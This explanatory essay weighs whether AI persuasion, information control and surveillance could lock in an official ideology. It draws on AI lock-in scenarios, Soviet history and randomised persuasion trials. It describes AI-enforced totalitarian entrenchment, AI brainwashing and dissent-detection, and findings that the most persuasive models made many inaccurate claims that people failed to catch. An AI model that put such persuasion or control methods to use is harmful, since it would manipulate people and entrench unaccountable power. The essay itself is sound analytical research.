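# Could AI persuasion, information control and monitoring keep an official ideology stable indefinitely?

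## The claim that AI could hold an ideology in place

An official ideology is a set of beliefs that a state or church declares binding and uses to justify its authority. Examples include Marxism-Leninism in the Soviet Union and Catholic doctrine in much of medieval Europe. Rulers have backed such beliefs with schools, censors, informers and police, but have repeatedly lost believers. Some writers now argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could prevent this. A ruler with enough of it could argue with each citizen individually, filter what they read and detect their doubts early. The question is whether these powers together could keep a population sincerely committed to an official ideology indefinitely, meaning for centuries at least.

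Three different outcomes are easily confused: belief in the ideology, outward conformity to it, and the survival of the regime. A regime can survive on obedience alone, at least for a while, and people can keep believing after the state that imposed the ideology has fallen, so evidence about one outcome is often weak evidence about the others.

### Terms

An *official creed* is the set of beliefs and values that a state or church declares binding and uses to justify its authority, such as a party doctrine that every schoolteacher must swear to uphold. *Ideological commitment* means sincerely holding the creed and being willing to make sacrifices for it, as when a party member turns down a better job abroad because she believes in what her country is building. *Outward conformity* means saying and doing what the creed demands, whatever one believes. For example, a clerk may applaud at every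 rally while thinking the speeches are nonsense.

*Ideological drift* is gradual change in what people believe, or in what they take the creed to mean. A church drifts if its members keep reciting a line about hell but, over three generations, come to read it as a metaphor. *Defection* is one person's loss of belief in the creed, whether open or hidden. A priest who stops believing but keeps saying Mass is a hidden defector.

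*Lock-in* is when some feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. A world government that gave the enforcement of its constitution to machines nobody could switch off would be an example. The philosopher Toby Ord speaks of features that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, avoid that phrase because whether change is possible depends on who has the option of changing what. Under their definition, it is unclear before a certain moment how some feature will turn out in the long run, and after that moment only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers may be able to change their views and never do so. This matters for creeds because a church council can always vote to revise its doctrine, so almost no creed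 in history would count as locked in if change had to be impossible.

*Persuasion*, as AI researchers mostly use the word, covers any attempt to change someone's mind through communication, honest or not. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by inventing evidence or playing on loneliness. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cautions that there may be no clear line between manipulation and other persuasion, since a speaker can mislead with a selection of true facts, and that people or AI systems instructed to change a mind will probably use both. An experiment can therefore show that AI persuades people without showing how. *Indoctrination* is teaching that aims to produce beliefs that later evidence will not change. It usually takes years and requires a listener, often a child, who cannot leave. *Censorship* limits which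 messages reach people. Deleting an article does not itself persuade anyone, but it may make propagandists' work easier.

### The argument in eight premises

The case for permanent commitment needs a good deal to be true at once:

1. Decay of belief helped to end past orders. If only armies and bankruptcies had brought them down, more faithful citizens would not have saved them.
2. AI moves individual minds better than human propagandists do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments in which it did better than expert humans in text conversations.
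3. The effects last, or the state can renew them as fast as they fade.
4. The state can shut out rival sources of information, including the sight of people living well under another system.
5. The state can see doubt early, before doubters find one another.
6. The effort does not create more resistance than it removes.
7. Children take the creed on, so that belief survives the death of the people who first held it.
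8. The creed and its keepers do not themselves change.

The conclusion is that a state or church with advanced AI can keep commitment to its creed stable indefinitely.

The argument depends on these premises in different ways. If premise 1 is false, AI might still preserve belief, but that would do little to preserve a regime. Premises 2 to 7 can partly make up for one another, because a country with no foreign news needs less persuasion, and one whose schools work well has fewer doubters to find. No other premise can make up for premise 8, because a population that believes whatever its leaders teach will give up the ideology if they start teaching something else.

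The number of premises is a reason for caution. If premises 2 to 8 each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and were independent, the conclusion would have a 48 per cent chance. They are surely not independent (a state that is good at censorship is probably good at surveillance too), so the actual figure would be somewhat higher. But one weak premise is enough to defeat the argument unless another premise can replace it.

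### How far its advocates go

The most thorough case for permanent stability depends very little on people believing the ideology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution could then store its values in AI minds and consult them about cases nobody foresaw. It could keep copies all over the world, with error-correcting codes, so that a faulty chip or an earthquake would not alter them. It could hand its army, police, industry and administration to AI systems that share its values, and have trusted systems test the others and reset any that drift. Replacing human generals would remove the risk of one changing sides. The three argue that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to build such an institution, it could pursue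 its agenda for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

The claim is about what is feasible, and the three authors discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to do it. They are confident that values could be stored and that an already dominant institution could be defended. They are less sure that engineers can give an AI the intended goals and keep those goals from shifting, although they expect that enough time and money would solve the problem.

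Dictators police ideas because they depend on soldiers and officials who might stop believing. Once loyal machines do that work, Finnveden and his co-authors see little or no reason to control what the rest of the population thinks, since it could not threaten the institution. One of their examples of a goal that AI could preserve is that people pay reverence to some particular religion. People could do this for a million years without believing in it. If their thesis is right, it supports premise 8 and means a ruler could manage without the other premises. It may also remove the ruler's motive to control belief, except where the creed itself requires sincere belief, as a church that cares about souls would.

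MacAskill had made a related case in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which likens society to molten glass that can still be shaped but may soon set. *What is lock-in* summarises his idea of value lock-in as a single ideology or value system, or a set of them, taking control of a region or the world and persisting for an extremely long time. AGI matters to him because software can be copied exactly and has no fixed lifespan, and because rapid technical progress could put one group so far ahead that no competing values remain to displace its own. He also sees a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists among the book's contentious claims.

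The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality is far from enough to keep values fixed. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not die either, but people keep rewriting it. For one set of values to rule forever, some power would have to keep its own values fixed and also take over the world. Hanson thinks only one proposed scenario comes close, in which a single AI very quickly outgrows everyone else, and he has long doubted that scenario.

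Hanson's examples apply only partly to AGI-run institutions. Nations change partly because their members die and new people replace them, and no nation can bring back its founders to check on their successors, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to do with stored AI minds. The examples apply fully to an ideology that depends on human belief, because believers would still age, learn, quarrel and have children under an unchanging AI ruler.

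In a later essay, MacAskill suggests a way around this difficulty. He thinks it is probably wrong to picture a dictatorship in a world with AGI as one whose subjects secretly hate it. Most of the inhabitants would be AI systems whose makers had chosen their preferences, and with enough technology, parents or governments could choose the preferences of human children too. The regime would not need to spy on a population designed to endorse it. MacAskill adds that rulers would not need all of this in place at the start, because a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty. The endorsement would be real, but it would come from creating new minds. It is a separate question whether AI could keep existing people, or children born in the ordinary way, loyal to the ideology.

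Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the strongest claim. He writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that models much more powerful than today's could probably brainwash "many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude" if they were present in people's daily lives for months or years. He also thinks that AI reading all of a country's communications might list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also count lie detection and surveillance among the tools of lock-in.

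Amodei's evidence for the brainwashing claim is thin. He points to "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions, and to people who take chatbots as romantic partners. These cases suggest that an AI can strongly influence some people who choose to spend long hours with it, but they provide little evidence about a reluctant majority or about whether anyone could steer the effect towards a particular doctrine. He considers the objection that people might be immunised against propaganda, but answers that any such defence would need comparably powerful AI, which the subjects of an autocracy would not have.

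### How likely, and for whose values

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, describes the danger as a totalitarian regime that could last for millennia. It names three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes so far: foreign enemies, resistance at home and the failure of successors to carry on. AI might counter each of them. Loss of faith among ordinary people enters that list only indirectly, through resistance and through what successors believe.

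The profile includes a rough estimate for the next century or so. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, for an overall chance of about 0.3 per cent. The result depends most on the last figure, which is a guess about how hard the rest of the world would fight back. Raising that figure to 50 per cent would bring the total to about 3 per cent.

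80,000 Hours also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not shrink, and rises to 25 per cent if only one is left. It therefore depends mostly on whether other countries remain outside the regime's control. That fits his view, which Finnveden and his co-authors cite, that Soviet party members lost their faith because they saw richer and happier societies abroad.

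*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because they cannot threaten an AI into confession or compliance, the technology moves easily across borders, and automation would leave them with growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. It disagrees with Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman largely about whether a state can get its AI systems to do what it wants. If a state cannot, then under premises 2 to 5 it would be giving the tools of control to systems it does not control. The point about redundant workers is weaker, because a state made rich by automation could pay them.

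The same tools could hold humane values in place as well as cruel ones. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that people might want to fix some basic human rights for good, or build institutions that resist every kind of change except democratic votes and moral reflection. MacAskill's book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which a society may have to lock in some institutions first to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. Hanson fears that any central power strong enough to do this could itself freeze values. *What is lock-in* proposes a rule that nobody may ever ban criticism as one value that might be safe to make permanent. An ideology with that rule could use an AI to guard its constitution, but it could not use premise 4, because shutting out rival sources would break the rule. An open society would therefore have fewer of these tools than a closed one.

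### An imaginary country

A hypothetical country of ten million adults with an official ideology helps show what stability would require. Nine million of them sincerely believe the ideology. The other million do not, but nearly all of them conform, so almost everyone would look like a believer to a visitor. The number of adults stays the same from year to year.

Suppose that 1 per cent of believers lapse each year, which is 90,000 people in the first year. If nobody replaced them, fewer than half of the original nine million would still believe after 69 years. To keep the share at nine in ten, the state must gain 90,000 believers a year, either from young people coming of age or from the million unbelievers. If it relied on the unbelievers alone, it would have to win over 9 per cent of them every year.

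Over longer periods, much smaller losses become serious. For at least eight in ten adults to believe after a thousand years, the net loss (those who lapse minus those who join) must average no more than about 0.012 per cent of believers a year, which is roughly 1,060 people in the first year. Even if everyone answered honestly, an opinion survey of ten thousand adults would have a margin of error more than fifty times as large as that loss.

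## How official creeds have lost their believers

Premise 1, that decay of belief helped to end past regimes, is not true of all of them. As 80,000 Hours points out, foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The Soviet Union is a better test, because no foreign army brought it down. According to McAllister and White's study of Russian political values, its Communist Party still had more than 19 million members in January 1990, less than two years before the state ceased to exist.

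### Four routes to disbelief

People can lose faith in a creed when they compare themselves with outsiders. How much the comparison weakens their faith depends on what the creed promised. Lenin wrote in 1919 that the productivity of labour mattered most for the victory of the new social system, a line quoted in PONARS Eurasia's *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (2014). Anyone with a foreign newspaper could therefore check Soviet communism's success against the West's. PONARS Eurasia counts the USSR and Japan as the only two major developing countries that partly closed the gap with the West between the 1920s and the 1960s, and Soviet development looked impressive until the 1970s. A church that promises salvation after death can't be tested this way, because a believer who visits a richer country may envy it but learns nothing about whether the promise is true.

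Belief can also fall without anyone changing their mind. In the imaginary country of ten million adults, nine in ten are believers. If no adult ever lapses or converts, but only eight in ten of those who come of age each year believe, the share of believers will have dropped to eight in ten by the time the last of the original adults dies. This process, in which a population's average belief changes because the young differ from the old who die, is called cohort replacement. It is slow and easy to miss because no individual has a change of heart to report.

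Scholars disagree about how much of the change in a society's beliefs comes from cohort replacement, in which younger generations succeed older ones. Mishler and Rose (2007), in *Generation, Age, and Time*, describe two schools of thought about how Russians learned new political attitudes after 1991. One holds that political attitudes form mostly in childhood, so a society needs decades and new generations to change. The other holds that adults relearn when their circumstances change, whatever their upbringing. The difference matters to a ruler because controlling schools can counter cohort replacement but does little to stop adults from changing their minds.

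A creed can lose its meaning through repetition. People keep reciting a formula because the occasion requires it, and gradually stop asking whether it is true. They have not rejected it, and might well tell a pollster they agree with it.

Finally, officials can lose their faith. They may do so in the same ways as everyone else, through comparison, generational change or boredom, but their case needs separate treatment because they command the police and the army.

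### What Soviet citizens believed

Nobody has good figures for belief inside the Soviet Union. Soviet sociologists rarely managed to survey a representative sample even on harmless topics, and few people would have answered political questions frankly. The best evidence comes from two large studies of people who left, conducted about thirty years apart.

In the early 1950s Harvard researchers questioned almost 3,000 refugees from Stalin's Soviet Union, found in camps for displaced people in occupied Europe. Older and less educated refugees were far more critical of the system than the young and well educated, who were relatively supportive. The Soviet Interview Project repeated the exercise with 2,793 emigrants who had settled in the United States. Between March 1983 and January 1984, interviewers asked them about their last normal period of life, defined as the five years before plans to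 emigrate disrupted it. For nine in ten, that period ended between 1978 and 1981.

The pattern had reversed. The economist James Millar, who directed the project, reports in its resulting volume, *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (Millar 1984), that the younger and better-educated emigrants were now the most alienated. Support for state control of the economy fell with each step up in schooling, even within primary and secondary school. The least satisfied people lived in the most desirable cities, had the best housing and earned the highest incomes.

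Millar finds that material rewards raised support when other things were equal. But schooling was producing critics faster than the economy could provide the rewards to placate them, which is a problem for any ruler who hopes to buy belief.

The two generations also judged the regime by different standards. Older emigrants remembered terror and war, thought Stalin's era the worst, and were fairly forgiving about the shortages of the 1970s. Younger ones thought Brezhnev's era the worst and judged the regime on its current performance. Millar suggests that this was partly because schools had taught them a sanitised official history of the Stalin years. If so, the censors unintentionally hurt the regime by hiding a past that would have made the present look better.

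The 2,793 emigrants were not typical of the Soviet population, since most were Jewish, nearly all came from cities, and all had left. Millar warns against reading the percentages as estimates for that population, and relies instead on differences between groups within the sample. The emigrants were less hostile than one might expect. When asked why they had left, 48 per cent mentioned family or friends, 46 per cent religion or ethnicity, and 43 per cent politics (they could give several reasons). Donna Bahry, a political scientist on the project, found that Jewish identity affected answers about nationality, but not answers to questions such as whether farming or medical care should be private.

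But differences between groups can also mislead. If unhappy young engineers were more likely to emigrate than unhappy pensioners, the sample would show a wider generation gap than the country had. The Harvard refugees were also a different population, mostly Russians and Ukrainians whom the war had uprooted. The abstract of a later research grant, on Grantome, states only that the pattern may have reversed. It seems reasonable to accept that educated young city-dwellers had become more critical than their elders by about 1980, without putting a number on the gap.

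Bahry's chapter also shows how little of this was visible. Nearly a fifth of the emigrants had been leaders or activists in official organisations, which ranged from housing committees to the Komsomol, the party's youth league, and another 30 per cent had been ordinary members. Only 2 per cent had taken a leading role in protests or other openly unconventional politics, and a further 10 per cent had taken part in at least one such activity. University graduates, the group most critical of the system, were nearly twice as active in the official organisations as people with a general secondary education or less. They did a large share of the system's voluntary work, so attendance was a poor guide to commitment.

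### A language nobody listened to

In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More*, a book about the last generation to grow up under Soviet rule, the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak offers an explanation for how people could take part so fully in something they hardly paid attention to. While Stalin lived, he had authority over the official language and corrected it, rather like an editor. After he died in 1953, nobody had that authority, so speakers and writers reused existing phrases unchanged in one setting after another. Yurchak calls the result "hypernormalized" language. In a passage reproduced in Filipp's notes on the book, he describes fixed and cumbersome forms whose literal meaning people often did not interpret, and could not easily have interpreted had they tried.

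Many of Yurchak's informants were not cynics. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick's review in the London Review of Books, *Everything Was For Ever, Until It Was No More*, describes Igor, a provincial Komsomol organiser in the late 1970s. He despised the league's tedious formalism, yet felt personally committed to its concern for the common good and credited the government with providing free hospitals and good education. Another informant, Mikhail, had always thought the idea of socialism profoundly correct and believed that everything would be fine once the distortions had gone. In ARTMargins' *Interview with Alexei Yurchak*, the interviewer remarks that most histories separate the party's stale language from the inventive language of private life, whereas Yurchak treats them as depending on each other. Fitzpatrick's summary calls for some caution, since dekoder holds that she misread central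 points of the book and notes that Yurchak wrote a reply.

Igor and Mikhail are hard to classify as believers or unbelievers because they had stopped listening to the doctrine but kept many of the values behind it. Polls from the end of the period suggest that others held similar views. Green Left's *Soviet polls reveal changing moods*, apparently from early 1991, cites a survey in which 48 per cent of Muscovites favoured a socialist society and 3 per cent favoured "communism". Green Left is a socialist newspaper and had reason to like that result, and the figures cover only Moscow. But the historian Stephen Kotkin, who has no such stake, also finds that the population still had a strong allegiance to socialism when reform began in the mid-1980s, according to the Independent Institute's review of his book *Armageddon Averted*.

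On Kotkin's account, the public lost much of its remaining faith during the reforms, when *glasnost*, the policy of openness, let people read about the labour camps and compare the official story with what had happened. If mass disbelief was partly a product of the reforms, it cannot be the main reason they began. Platt and Nathans (2011), in *Socialist in Form*, note that Yurchak is reluctant to use his analysis to explain why the Soviet Union fell. His book shows that people can stop listening to a creed for decades while the state carries on, which is, if anything, a reason to doubt that hollow language brings a state down.

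### Disbelief at the top

Even if the public was still fairly attached to socialism, its rulers may have lost faith in it. In *Political Will and Personal Belief* (1999), Paul Hollander, a political scientist who fled Hungary after the failed revolt of 1956, argued that the system collapsed less because of popular discontent than because its rulers' attitudes had changed. He thought that in a highly authoritarian state everything depends on the ruling elite's self-assurance, which requires deeply held beliefs as well as privileges.

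Hollander's evidence is twenty-two life stories of Soviet and East European communists, among them defectors, party leaders and secret policemen. *Disillusion and the Soviet Demise* (Reichman, 2000) gives a full account of this evidence. When these people explained their loss of conviction, some blamed individuals such as Stalin for corrupting a good design. Others first cited the economy, which failed to deliver and lagged behind the West. They least often concluded that the theory itself was flawed. Hollander also noticed that officials could see a great deal that contradicted the creed and carry on, as long as the overall structure of belief, routine and privilege stayed in place.

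Reichman, a historian, finds Hollander's book useful but its main claim unproven. He objects that memoirs are often self-serving, that former communists writing in the 1990s had good reason to say they had always had doubts, and that twenty-two people cannot represent a whole elite. His best objection concerns timing. Hollander says the early defectors had reached the same diagnosis as the later leaders, but their disillusion did not spread and bring the system down decades sooner, so something else must have changed.

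Reichman also raises a rival explanation, from David Kotz and Fred Weir, that much of the elite dismantled the system because they stood to get rich. Kotkin's history gives this some support. It describes officials taking state property for themselves, and says that many had already abandoned socialism and the rest were willing to once they could profit. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a factory director who sincerely thought private ownership was theft would presumably have been slower to acquire the factory. But if greed was enough to overcome the convictions that remained, they were doing little to keep the system stable.

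Caplan's 2008 chapter on totalitarianism puts more weight on the richer and happier societies that officials saw abroad. In extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he argues that a regime lasts only if its next leaders are as committed as the present ones. But while it has rivals, it will fall dangerously behind unless it lets those future leaders learn from the outside world, and what they learn also demoralises them.

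Caplan adds in Econlib's *The Idea Trap* that economic failure alone cannot explain the timing. Living standards in communist countries had never been higher than when the reforms began, and earlier failures had often led to more radical socialism, as when disappointment with the Soviet model inspired Mao's Great Leap Forward. He concludes that the leadership simply lost faith. His point about living standards is weaker than it looks, because communism was supposed to overtake capitalism, so a growing gap with the West could discredit the creed even as living standards rose.

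According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in both the Soviet Union and China. The paper contrasts this with an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that longer lives alone would not free a regime from the problem of succession, though it does not refute Caplan, since rulers ousted by rivals also have successors.

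Caplan and Kotkin disagree sharply about Mikhail Gorbachev, the successor who mattered most. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2010), calls Gorbachev and his generation half-hearted communists who were not evil enough to keep power. He thinks Stalin in the same position would have murdered a few million people and would still be in charge. Kotkin takes nearly the opposite view of Gorbachev, quoting the Yugoslav dissident Milovan Djilas, who said in 1988 that Gorbachev, unlike Brezhnev, struck him as "a true believer". The Soviet Union was "lethargically stable" in 1985, and a cynic might have left it alone, but Gorbachev could not because he thought socialism could do better. Nikita Khrushchev had blamed socialism's failures on Stalin and promised a return to Lenin. That excuse was no longer available by Gorbachev's time, so when he admitted that the system needed reform, people concluded that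 socialism itself was at fault.

If Kotkin is right, more sincere belief at the top would have meant more reform, and reform ended the Soviet system. Advocates of AI-enforced commitment rarely discuss this problem. The two views can be reconciled if Gorbachev believed in socialism but not in killing large numbers of people for it. In that case, it was the willingness to use violence that had decayed since Stalin, and a programme that made officials love the creed would not necessarily have restored it.

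### Regimes that outlast belief

The main objection to premise 1 is that regimes can last a long time without believers. Official Soviet language had begun to grow rigid in the 1950s, and by about 1980 the educated young were disaffected, yet the state lasted until 1991. Rulers have many other ways to keep power, such as paying supporters, purging rivals, rigging elections and censoring the news. China is the most important example. Its Communist Party is still in power, although after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy, which is hard to reconcile with Mao's creed.

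Kotkin argues that officials' belief can be irrelevant for years and then matter enormously within a few weeks. He made this argument in an interview with Princeton University about *Uncivil Society*, his book on the end of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. He observes that the dissidents of 1989 had been just as brave in 1979 and 1985, and that crowds had filled the streets before without bringing down a regime. So neither courage nor crowds can explain why the regimes fell when they did.

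He looks instead at the establishment. When the regime was imposed on Romania in the 1940s, the country had fewer than a thousand communists, but they were certain that history was on their side and were ready to lie and kill for their cause. By the 1980s the communist establishments of Eastern Europe were enormous and controlled all the resources, but they had lost that certainty. They were falling further behind the West. From 1970 Poland and East Germany had borrowed foreign currency to buy Western technology, hoping to repay the loans with exports. But they had little that the West wanted to buy, so they took new loans to pay off the old ones and came to depend on the capitalists they had meant to surpass.

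At the end of 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would no longer guarantee the survival of Eastern Europe's communist governments, although it still had more than 600,000 troops in the region. Crowds gathered in 1989 and set off what Kotkin calls a political bank run, in which each sign of weakness encouraged more people to join. Officials had to decide whether to fight for the system, and most were not prepared to. A million people also gathered in Tiananmen Square in Beijing that year, and in June the Chinese leadership sent in the army.

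The contrast with China helps Kotkin less than it first appears. The New York Review of Books (1991) compared Beijing with the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, in which eight hardliners tried to save the Soviet system. The hardliners in both cities turned straight to force, without asking for support in the name of communist doctrine. The difference was that Deng sided with the hardliners in Beijing and had just enough authority to overcome divisions in the army, while Gorbachev did not join the plotters in Moscow. The essay suggests that Soviet communism might conceivably have survived if he had. There is little sign that faith in Marxism made the Chinese leaders willing to shoot, and fear of losing power, or of chaos, may have been enough.

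A later review in The New York Review of Books criticises *Uncivil Society* for treating 1989 as little more than an implosion of the establishment, and warns against treating any one element as the key. Kotkin's list of causes is broader than that criticism implies, since it includes debt, Gorbachev's decision and the crowds. But the list makes it hard to tell how much demoralisation contributed, because governments that were bankrupt and had just lost their protector might have given up even if their officials had still believed.

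Decay of belief was not enough to cause collapse. The Soviet Union lasted for years despite a good deal of it, and China's rulers survived a crisis without even invoking their doctrine. Regimes can also fall without it, as some did when foreign armies destroyed them. In the Soviet bloc it was probably one of several conditions for collapse. Officials who were sure of their cause would have been more likely to order troops to fire, and loss of confidence made debt, reform and protest more dangerous. Premise 1 is only that decay of belief helped cause collapse, and this holds for the Soviet bloc.

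But the beliefs that mattered were mostly those of a few people at the top. If Kotkin is right that ordinary Soviet citizens were still attached to socialism in 1985, an AI that kept them attached would not have changed the outcome. To do that, it would have had to keep the Politburo and the generals attached to a version of socialism they would kill for.

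## How strongly AI changes minds, and what tailoring adds

To keep anyone attached to an ideology, an AI must influence what people believe. Premise 2 is that AI does this better than human propagandists. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people in randomised trials, which are much better evidence than the cases of chatbot delusion and romance that Amodei cites.

### How a persuasion trial works

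Participants read a statement about policy, for example that the minimum wage should rise, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a treatment or control group. The treatment group chats with an AI instructed to win them over to one side. The control group usually chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again.

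The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 51, the effect is 10 points. Some people change their answer just because they are asked twice, so without the control group, researchers would have credited the AI with 11 points. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

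### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials. In these trials, 76,977 adults in the UK talked about politics with one of 19 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across everything the researchers tried was 9.4 points.

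Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size differed by 3.5 points. They had different post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

The researchers also did their own post-training. Teaching models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no clear difference, but a second method did. They trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the separate model selected the most promising one. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial ones only 0.6 points more. One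 small open model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A poor state could therefore build a persuasive AI, but so could exiles or a banned church, so this helps a regime only if it can keep their chatbots out.

The model's instructions mattered too. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques borrowed from human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

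More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' factual claims were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other prompts. They suspect that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. That was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It remains unclear whether a state would gain much from an AI that was free to lie.

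They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, with about 30 per cent of the AI's claims inaccurate.

### AI against human experts

Those trials did not compare AI with human persuaders. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported an early comparison, in which the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers. Its spoken conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person.

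By 2026 AI was ahead in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the four experiments that Clark's newsletter reported. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Three of the experiments measured opinions on policy, with these results:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
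|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Lay people who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experts were well prepared and had good reason to try. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers estimated each person's effect separately, and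 nobody's was higher than the AI's average.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

This makes the result harder to apply to a priest or a party organiser, who mostly talks rather than types. People speak much faster than they type, so some of AI's advantage may disappear in conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) shows that spoken chats with an AI can shift opinions even when nobody has instructed it to persuade, but its comparison group had no such chat, so it doesn't show whether AI would beat a human speaker. The debaters and canvassers were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a priest who has known a family for twenty years might do better.

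A state also spreads its message through broadcasts and posters, for which the closest comparison is political advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. A conversation with an AI raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 14. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. Some of the AI's larger effect may be due to the extra time.

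Chen and colleagues also found consistent differences between companies' models. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the estimated effects ranged from 19 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12 for xAI's Grok 4, with models from OpenAI and Google in between. The estimates were imprecise, but the order was much the same in the first experiment.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because it gives people more information. They measure this by claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, such as "rents rose by 8 per cent last year". The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the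 number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

The claims did not need to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

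The facts themselves may not be what persuades people. A slower AI makes fewer claims, but it also writes fewer words and gives people more time to think of objections, so the experiment shows that length and speed matter together but not why. Chen and colleagues also tested a facts-and-evidence prompt, which made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. In their conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had no clear relation to how far people's opinions moved. The strongest predictor was urging people to act, for example by calling a state representative, though a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone it is already persuading. The claim-density explanation fits the British results well, but it may not hold for every model or audience.

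If it does hold, it should suit some creeds better than others. A ruling party can supply plenty of figures about hospitals and harvests, while a church that asks people to believe in life after death has fewer checkable claims to offer, although it could still cite scripture and history at length.

### From opinions to actions

Ideological commitment includes a willingness to make sacrifices, so changing people's opinions is not enough to produce it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first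 experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The researchers found no significant correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it collected. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. If the AI got people to sign by changing their minds, the two should have risen together, though with so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. The facts-and-evidence strategy also suggests that belief and action respond to different things. It was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures. It raised the share who signed by 16 points, compared with 24 for a strategy that let the AI combine every technique.

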